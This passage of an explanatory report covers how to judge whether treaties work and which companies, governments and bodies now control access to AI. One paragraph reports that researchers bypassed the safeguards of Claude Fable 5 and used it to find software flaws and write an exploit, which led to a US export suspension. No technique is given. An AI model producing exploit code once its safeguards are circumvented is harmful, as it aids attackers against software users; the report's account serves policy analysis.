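A sunset clause reverses this, because the agreement ends unless members renew it. Koremenos and colleagues note that agreements on commodities typically run for five to seven years before governments have to renegotiate them. With such a clause, an institution cannot survive simply because nobody bothers to close it. Governments may also accept stricter terms if they know the terms will end. But useful limits can end too, and a party that dislikes them may simply wait. Critics of the 2015 nuclear deal with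 Iran objected on these grounds to its main limit on enrichment, which was due to last 15 years.

Renewal is hardest when new circumstances help one side and hurt the other. In the earlier treaty example, the country gained from an expiry date because it could renew when the news was good. If good news for that country is always bad news for its partner, one of them will always refuse to renew. The treaty is then worth only 20, the value of its first five years.

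The main advantage of interim agreements during a short window is that they let governments start work before settling the hardest questions. But temporary terms may last, because those who benefit from them have little reason to complete a permanent agreement. Intelsat's founders reduced this risk by committing themselves to renegotiate. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had no such commitment. Governments began to apply it provisionally in 1948, expecting it to become part of a new International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved the new organisation, and the provisional agreement remained the basis of world trade rules until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

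## How can anyone tell whether a governance choice mattered?

A review date or sunset clause helps only if governments can tell by then whether the rule has worked. This is unusually hard for an international treaty, because governments choose whether to join and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

### Why a useless treaty can look successful

Suppose there are 100 states. Eighty have little interest in nuclear weapons, and each has a 2% chance of trying to get them. The other 20 have dangerous enemies or ambitious leaders, and each has a 40% chance. Diplomats then draft a treaty against nuclear weapons that has no effect on any state's behaviour. All 80 uninterested states join, because they lose nothing by joining, and so do five of the other 20.

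On average, 3.6 of the 85 members will seek a bomb, or about 4%. Six of the 15 states outside the treaty will, or 40%. Members seem almost ten times less likely to seek a bomb even though the treaty has prevented nothing, because the whole gap is a selection effect.

Now suppose the treaty works. Ten of the tempted states join, perhaps because their allies press them to, and inspections cut each state's chance of seeking a bomb from 40% to 10%.

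| | Useless treaty | Useful treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted states that join | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Their chance of seeking a bomb after joining | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all members that seek a bomb | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Share of non-members that seek a bomb | 40% | 40% |
| Expected attempts worldwide | 9.6 | 6.6 |

A researcher who knew only the overall rates for members and non-members could hardly tell these treaties apart, even though the useful one prevents three out of about ten attempts. The researcher would have to compare tempted members with tempted non-members. Under the useless treaty, the rate is 40% for both groups, while under the useful one it is 10% for tempted members and 40% for tempted non-members.

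The NPT's effect is hard to measure because governments hide their nuclear ambitions. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a government that wants a bomb has good reason to pretend it doesn't. Some countries' aims also change after they join the treaty. A new leader who wants a bomb may find it awkward to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan. Hidden motives also weaken the studies of nuclear assistance.

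Comparing members with non-members can also make a good treaty look worse than it is. A state gives up the bomb partly because its rivals do. If a treaty reduces tension across a region, a country that never joined may lose interest in the bomb as well, and in a simple comparison its restraint will look like evidence against the treaty.

### When a treaty asks for very little

Governments keep most of their treaty promises, even where nobody punishes violations. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and others concluded that enforcement mattered little. They thought most breaches came from vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or economic changes that nobody could control, so they expected advice and technical help to achieve more than sanctions.

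Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but drew a different lesson from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either place. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less may choose easier music, so she can learn little from the wrong notes unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

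Governments choose which treaties to join, so they may comply with a treaty only because it requires what they already planned to do. Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country was going to cut its tariffs by 10% anyway, a treaty that requires a 10% cut has no depth, and even perfect compliance doesn't show that the treaty changed anything.

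Downs and colleagues used a simple model of two countries to show why deeper tariff cuts need longer punishments. Each country starts with tariffs of 100% and would like the other to lower its tariffs while it keeps its own. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its tariffs for a time. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to make both comply. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. With the numbers they chose, even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

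The history of arms control fits this fairly well. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its signatories, and they violated it much more often. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than Japan had announced. In the 1990s, governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and at the same time made it much easier for the WTO to authorise retaliation.

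Some deep agreements had little enforcement. The START treaty of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues accept this as an exception, but add that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the Soviet Union's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. That is reasonable, but it reveals a weakness in their argument. A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, and a critic who assumed something different about that could make a shallow treaty look deep. A shallow treaty can also be useful if it gives governments a reason to meet and makes a later, stricter agreement easier.

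### How much did the Non-Proliferation Treaty do?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (Defense One, 2015) counted nine nuclear-armed countries, and Joseph Nye gave the same number in *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* (Project Syndicate, 2024). Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty often credit the treaty with the difference between Kennedy's warning and the actual number.

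But Kennedy's figure is a poor counterfactual. He wanted to alarm people into action, and he shared the common assumption that most countries able to build a bomb would do so. Some of the most capable countries ratified the treaty late, including West Germany in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Both had signed by early 1970, and signing may have influenced them, but they had already gone without a bomb throughout the 1960s.

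Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites in 1991, but Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995 and Brazil did not join until 1998. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined. In these cases, membership confirmed a decision to turn away from nuclear weapons that leaders had already made. Joining did not stop Iraq and Libya from working on the bomb.

Alliances are another possible explanation for why so few countries built nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and many others, which gave them less need for bombs of their own. It also threatened allies that tried to build them. Cost mattered too, since a small country that built a nuclear arsenal would have had less to spend on its other forces. *Durable institution under fire?* places the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success in the Cold War, when two superpowers dominated world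 politics, and in the period of American dominance that followed. If the treaty works only when strong states want it to, those states deserve some of the credit.

But the treaty and American pressure also worked together. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s. Under pressure from Washington, it ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium plant the next year. The threat to its alliance with the United States was probably decisive, but the treaty gave Washington something definite to ask for, and inspectors could then check whether South Korea kept its word. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists such information about compliance among the main reasons to expect the treaty to work, because it makes cheating riskier. It adds that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from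 the treaty.

Statistical studies disagree about whether NPT membership reduces proliferation. Of 13 that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to account for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched each member, in a given year, with a non-member that was very similar, including in its estimated chance of joining. In the matched group, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

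Matching cannot remove hidden differences between countries, such as a president's private wish for a bomb, and these could make the treaty look more effective than it is. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that statistics may be unable to settle the question. Historians still disagree about when some weapons programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, changing one date can alter a result.

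The NPT probably reduced the number of countries that sought a bomb, though a sixfold difference between members and similar non-members likely exaggerates its direct effect. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it also restrained countries that never joined.

### A score from zero to one

A treaty can make a difference and still fall far short of what was possible. Helm and Sprinz (1999) proposed a score that covers both questions. They developed it for environmental regimes, the sets of rules that states agree on for a problem such as acid rain. For something people want less of, such as pollution, the score is

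(no-regime outcome − actual outcome) / (no-regime outcome − best possible outcome).

Suppose a group of countries under an international pollution regime emits 60 units. Without the regime they would have emitted 100, and with perfect cooperation they would emit 20. The regime has achieved 40 of a possible 80 units of reduction, so its score is 0.5. But the 100 is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the regime, and the score would be very different if that guess were wrong.

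| No-regime guess | Actual | Best possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same air, the same treaty and the same measurements.

Helm and Sprinz applied the score to a 1985 agreement in which European countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. They interviewed experts from governments, environmental groups and universities in ten countries, asked what would have happened without the agreement, and averaged the answers with those of another long-standing expert. They could not rely on comparing emissions before and after the agreement, partly because Eastern European economies had collapsed and many factories had stopped polluting.

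They used a model to estimate the best possible outcome. Suppose removing one more tonne of sulphur costs a country $50 and prevents $30 of damage at home and $40 downwind. The country will not remove it if it considers only itself, but will if it also counts its neighbours' losses, because the total benefit is $70. In the best outcome, every country cuts emissions until removing the next tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne would do across all countries.

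Across Europe, emissions fell by 49%. The experts thought emissions would have fallen by 41% without the regime. The regime scored 0.39, which implies that the best possible cut was a little over 60%. The score would have been about 0.24 if the experts had guessed four points higher, and about 0.49 if they had guessed four points lower. These figures hold the best possible cut fixed, but it would change too, because Helm and Sprinz used the experts' guesses to work out how much each government cared about pollution. For nitrogen oxides, another cause of acid rain, they had only one expert's guesses and found a score of 0.31.

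*Assessing the effectiveness of international environmental agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005), however, found no clear effect of the sulphur agreement itself on emissions after adjusting statistically for countries' choice of whether to join.

In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal summarise and answer several criticisms of the score by the political scientist Oran Young. Young thought that a baseline in which each country does what suits it best is too pessimistic, so the score gives regimes too much credit. Experiments seem to support him. When researchers give people money to keep or put into a shared fund, selfish players should contribute nothing, but people put in 40–60% on average in a single round. Hovi and colleagues reply that such players evidently care about more than their own money, and that a good baseline would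 already include this.

Young also objected that the score leaves out side effects and how a regime distributes its gains. This seriously limits its use for studying who benefits. Two agreements could have the same score even if the poorest countries paid for most of the cuts under one and the richest paid under the other.

The score also does not measure how much a regime achieved in total. If the best possible outcome is zero pollution and a ban achieves it, the ban scores 1 whether the countries would otherwise have emitted 100 units or five.

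### The Montreal Protocol and the world avoided

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has a better reputation than almost any other environmental treaty. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in spray cans and refrigerators and that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments later tightened the limits into an almost complete ban, and the world has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

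A 2009 study led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of ozone-depleting gases kept growing by 3% a year. In its model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By about 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern hemisphere's middle latitudes.

The chemistry in such models is well established, but the growth rate is an assumption about how people would have behaved. At 3% a year, production would have grown roughly tenfold in the 78 years between the protocol and 2065. Governments seem unlikely to have allowed this as sunburn and crop damage got worse. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol. The simulation is therefore strong evidence about the effects of unlimited CFCs, but not about what governments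 would have done without a treaty.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler came close to the opposite view, arguing in a paper quoted by Downs and colleagues that the protocol "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". Their published study of 1997 examined cuts made in the late 1980s and found that richer countries cut more, a pattern that fits voluntary action. The protocol's first limit, a freeze at 1986 levels, began only in mid-1989, so most of these cuts came before it.

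The protocol may have caused some of the early cuts, even though they came before its limits took effect. Governments signed it in September 1987, and a chemical company that expected a legal limit in 1989 had good reason to start looking for substitutes at once.

Murdoch and Sandler's evidence also covers only the first and easiest stage of the phase-out. Rich countries had much to gain from protecting the ozone layer and could afford substitutes. Poorer countries were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The protocol gave them more time, and from 1991 a fund paid their extra costs, which have since come to more than $3 billion. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to set up the fund. It is much harder to argue that these countries would have phased out CFCs as quickly without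 the protocol.

A later episode supports this. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that should have been out of production, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Some firms clearly still found CFCs profitable, so complying with the ban meant giving up profit. The treaty also gave other governments a clear rule to cite.

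A fair estimate of the Montreal Protocol's effect would probably measure how much sooner countries stopped using CFCs because of it. Suppose they would otherwise have stopped ten years later. At about a million tonnes a year, roughly the level of the late 1980s, they would have used another 10 million tonnes, and the gases stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. The protocol can therefore deserve much credit even if the worst simulations of a world without it would never have come true.

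### Do most treaties fail?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to answer this question for treaties in general. Hoffman said in Democracy Without Borders that his team worked on it for ten years, searching 11 databases and 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, and pooled the estimates from the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

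Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on other subjects, including human rights and the environment, mostly did not. Enforcement also seemed to matter. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that stronger enforcement could make environmental treaties more effective, which is close to what Downs and colleagues would expect.

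The title overstates the evidence. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and many are routine agreements on matters such as air routes or double taxation that nobody has thought worth evaluating. The 224 studies cover only treaties that researchers found interesting and had data on. A study that finds no clear effect may also have included too few countries to detect a modest one.

Pooling studies does not remove selection effects either, if most of the studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. Selection could make trade treaties look more effective than they are, because countries whose firms already do a lot of business with each other are more likely to sign one. It could also make human-rights treaties look less effective than they are.

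Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused child labour to rise. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, most of them within a few years of its adoption in 1989. Researchers therefore have almost no non-members to compare with members, and have to rely on small differences in when countries joined. Governments that join may also start counting child workers more carefully, which would raise the recorded number even if no more children were working.

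The finding on enforcement is more plausible, but it also calls for caution. Trade agreements often allow retaliation and human-rights agreements rarely do, which makes it hard to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of a treaty's subject. Adding penalties to an existing treaty might also drive away the countries whose behaviour most needs to change.

### Methods that come closer to an answer

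Researchers can measure a rule's effect more reliably when it is almost a matter of chance who falls under it, as it was with Celera's genes. Treaty membership is seldom that close to random. Researchers could instead look for something that influenced which countries joined but had no other effect on the outcome. The dispute over using settler deaths to study colonial institutions shows how hard it is to find a convincing example.

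When only one place adopts a rule, researchers can estimate what would have happened without it by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places that did not adopt the rule. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used one to study a tobacco-control programme that California began after a vote in 1988. No single state resembled California closely enough, so they combined several states whose cigarette sales, taken together, had followed almost the same path as California's before the programme. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the mix predicted. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each of the other states, as if it had adopted the programme. Hardly any showed a gap as large as California's, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

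The method is weaker for treaties. Two studies applied versions of it to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found little evidence that its targets cut emissions in the major countries they studied. Nada Maamoun (2019) estimated a cut of about 7%. Economies outside the protocol differ in many ways from those inside it, so the estimate can change depending on which countries are in the mix. Factories may also have moved from members to non-members, which would raise emissions in the artificial twin and make the treaty look more effective than it was.

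Historians can sometimes find out directly why a government acted. Suppose a cabinet dropped a weapons programme in the year it joined the NPT. If the treaty was the reason, the minutes should show ministers worrying about inspectors or about breaking a promise. If an alliance was the reason, they should show an ally's threat or guarantee, and the decision may come before anyone mentions the treaty. A good historian writes down what each explanation predicts before opening the files. Even so, Helm and Sprinz warn that this approach relies heavily on the individual researcher's judgement. Ministers also give false reasons, and governments usually keep the most useful papers secret for decades.

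All these methods are harder to apply to a single, fast-changing technology such as AI. Only a few companies and countries lead the field, so researchers have few cases from which to build a synthetic control. Rules also spread across borders. If a European law leads an American company to change its product everywhere, researchers can no longer use the United States to see what would have happened without the law.

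The baseline is much less certain when a technology spreads quickly. Suppose 1,000 clinics use an AI system when a programme to spread it begins, and 8,000 use it three years later. If the number would have doubled every 14 months without the programme, about 5,900 clinics would have had the system anyway, and the programme added 2,100. If it would have doubled every ten months, about 12,100 clinics would have had the system, and the programme held adoption back. Whether the programme succeeded or failed therefore depends on a four-month difference in the assumed doubling time. A similar disagreement would hardly matter for a technology that spreads by 2% a year.

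Rules meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to judge. If a safety rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of going ten years without one rises only from 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very little evidence that the rule worked.

Institutions can still make some choices in ways that produce better evidence. If 200 clinics apply for an AI system and there is money for 100, a lottery would create a fair comparison, as it did for electricity in Kenya. If the money will eventually cover all 200, a lottery can decide which clinics receive it first. Neither method works for a worldwide safety rule, but before the rule takes effect, governments could publish forecasts of what will happen with and without it. Later researchers would then have a baseline set before the outcome was known. Forecasters with no stake in the rule should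 make some of these predictions, because a government that wants credit for the rule has a reason to predict disaster without it.

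## Which institutions now decide who gains from AI?

Any new institution for AI would have to improve on existing arrangements. At the end of 2026, who gains from AI is decided mainly by a few companies and the US government, which has shown that it can cut off access to both chips and finished models. International bodies have much less to give or withhold.

### Who uses AI, and who owns it

Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. In the first half of the year, the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, which Microsoft described as a widening divide. In relative terms, use rose by just under 8% in both groups, so the North's rate remained about 1.75 times the South's.

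Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025 found that countries with 1% higher income per person used its Claude models about 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. The index leaves out China, where Anthropic does not sell, and people in poorer countries may prefer free rivals. A study of ChatGPT by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, published the same month, found that use grew especially fast in countries with incomes of $10,000 to $40,000 per person.

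Computing power is far more concentrated than AI use. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample of large AI machines and China about 15%. The sample covers only a fraction of the world's total, so these shares are approximate. Companies owned 80% of the computing power in the sample, up from 40% in 2019. Researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

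Hardware suppliers have made the largest profits. Nvidia, the American chip designer, made a profit of about $120 billion in its financial year to January 2026, while OpenAI was still spending more than it earned. OpenAI's investors were therefore paying for some of the benefit that ChatGPT's users received. This fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create, but low prices may not last once investors want a return.

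A student in Lagos can use a model that runs in Virginia, so a country can benefit from AI without its own data centres, as long as the supplier and the supplier's government continue to allow access.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government closed that connection for 19 days. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

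| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Export controls take effect, and Anthropic suspends it for everyone | Export controls take effect, and Anthropic suspends it for everyone |
| 26 June | No access | The government approves more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
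| 1 July | Users worldwide regain access | Approved US organisations have access, and talks continue about other partners |

The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

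American institutions regained access to Anthropic's Mythos model first. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the approved group included major companies and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "certain trusted partners", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), and Anthropic said they operated and defended critical infrastructure. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that Fable 5 then returned worldwide. Mythos 5 remained less widely available, and even after the controls ended, Anthropic was working with the government on access for its remaining American and foreign partners.

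The reason for the order is in dispute. Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Engadget also mentions reported fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that others blamed Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, or its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger. But if its test is right, blocking Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who could use another model.

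Anthropic made concessions before the models returned. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, computing power for testing and quick warnings about ways around its safeguards. In a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Froman points out, so this approval process had no statute behind it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process.

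The suspension probably did little direct harm, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and most could go back to an older model. Foreign governments have more reason to worry about another suspension. Froman thinks they must now choose between American models that they could lose at any moment and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly less capable. The suspension also hurt American customers, which probably gave the US government a reason to settle quickly. If companies learn to check customers' nationality instantly, a similar order could exempt Americans, and the government would face less domestic pressure to lift it.

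### Chips, and packages built around them

Controls on chips are older, and they reach further because a country without chips cannot train large models or run many copies of them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have got almost nothing. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

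The United States turned to individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. These conditions resemble the American practice of supplying nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards. Such deals suit rich states with something to offer Washington. Poor countries face no special ban, but a licence is of little use to a government that cannot pay for the chips or the electricity.

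The rules for China now affect who receives money as well as who gets chips. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider sales of somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. A seller could ship to China no more than half of what it sold in the United States, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. A 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the country gave the US Treasury a share of the sale.

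President Trump also wants other countries to buy American AI. His July 2025 order set up a programme to export "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies together supplies the chips, data systems, models and applications. Federal agencies can support the packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. A ministry of health that bought one might have a working system years sooner than if it assembled the parts itself. But it would depend on American suppliers at every level, and after June 2026 it would have to weigh the risk of another suspension. The programme is meant to win customers, and nothing in the order entitles a country that can't pay to a package.

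### What the companies have promised

Companies make most of the everyday decisions about access to AI. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, a plan that normally cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other places it does not serve, wherever those companies were based. Neither firm needed a government's permission, and either could reverse its decision.

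AI companies' ownership terms matter more for how the gains are divided. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would have gone to the charity that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft received about 27%, and staff and other investors received the rest.

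Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take the first $1 trillion, and the Foundation keeps its 26%.

| Total value paid to owners | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and much worse if AI transforms the economy, the outcome the caps were designed for. The Foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the difference. New share issues could widen it by diluting the Foundation's stake. OpenAI argues that it could not have raised enough money with the caps in place. That may be true, and a large share of a company that fell behind would have been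 worth little.

The OpenAI Foundation began by committing $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's risks. It appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. But its own board decides who benefits, and no country or patient has a claim on the funds.

Anthropic has no comparable rule for sharing profits, though its founders have personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Its safeguard instead concerns control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

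Both firms are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people would benefit from the public purpose. If OpenAI tripled its prices in Kenya, Kenyans could not sue over the promise of "broadly distributed benefits" in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have more leverage over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and negotiated conditions for the 2025 restructuring. Those conditions mostly protect the Foundation's control and its oversight of safety, and don't set prices or specify which countries OpenAI should serve.

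### The UN's panel, dialogue and fund

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss them. In July 2026 the panel released its first report and the Dialogue held its first session, both in Geneva.

Neither UN effort can compel anyone to act, and the panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) points out that these efforts cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate it. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, thinks the UN deals only with AI's effects and is absent from the places where companies build and test it. No multilateral body has staff who can examine a laboratory's work,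 whereas Britain and the United States both test models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

A shared assessment could still help a small country without its own specialists, for instance by letting officials check a supplier's claims. The panel is too new for anyone to know whether it will.

The UN's proposed fund would address access more directly. In February 2026 Guterres called for a global fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. If an advanced chip costs $30,000, that would buy 100,000 chips and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or training. The two Gulf companies together had American permission to buy up to 70,000. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, as they are to the IAEA's technical cooperation fund, but the IAEA also collects compulsory dues, which the proposed fund would not.

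The United States opposes giving the UN a larger role. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would slow adoption, and that each country should keep its independence and use the best technology available, which he took to be American. The worry about delay is reasonable, given how long international rules for seabed mining have taken. But it applies more to regulation than to a fund for training and computing power, which wouldn't require anyone to ask permission. Under common rules, the United States also could no longer decide alone who may use American models.

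### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken the opposite position and started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The first signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November there were 38 signatories, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. The list included no member of the G7 or the European Union when The Business Times reviewed it for *The real purpose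 of Waico, China’s AI club*.

WAICO's tasks are all civilian. It is supposed to train people, coordinate technical standards, encourage open-source development, and match members that need AI with members that can supply it. As Magliveras describes it, the agreement does not require members to provide a set amount of computing power or money for any of these tasks.

A council of all members makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. If all 38 signatories join, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them, fewer than half the membership, could pass a decision. China could in principle lose such a vote, but the other members will find it hard to overrule the country that hosts the organisation and makes most of the technology they hope to receive.

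WAICO members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which charges the least developed countries much less. WAICO can also earn income from its projects and, if the council approves, accept money from companies and individuals. Its funding is more secure than the UN fund's because members must pay dues, though under the agreement the council decides how large those dues are.

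The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China announced the first ratification on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The low threshold lets WAICO begin quickly, at the risk that a handful of members will write rules for the rest. Magliveras worries that it could start as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

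Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first meeting in Beijing where, before the legal details were settled, Iran asked for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries. Whether WAICO can provide that access is the test of whether it adds anything. Chinese companies already give away capable models, and did so before WAICO existed. A government that can't afford the machines to run them would gain from subsidised computing power, but very little from another declaration that access should be fair.

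WAICO may have influence without legal power, as The Business Times argues. If officials from 38 countries train on Chinese systems and adopt the same technical standards, their ministries may later find Chinese products easier to buy. The American export programme would have a similar effect for American products. A country may do best by taking part in both, at least while neither side makes it choose. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador has invited the United States to join WAICO, and that observers regard the organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips.

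### Washington and Beijing talk about accidents

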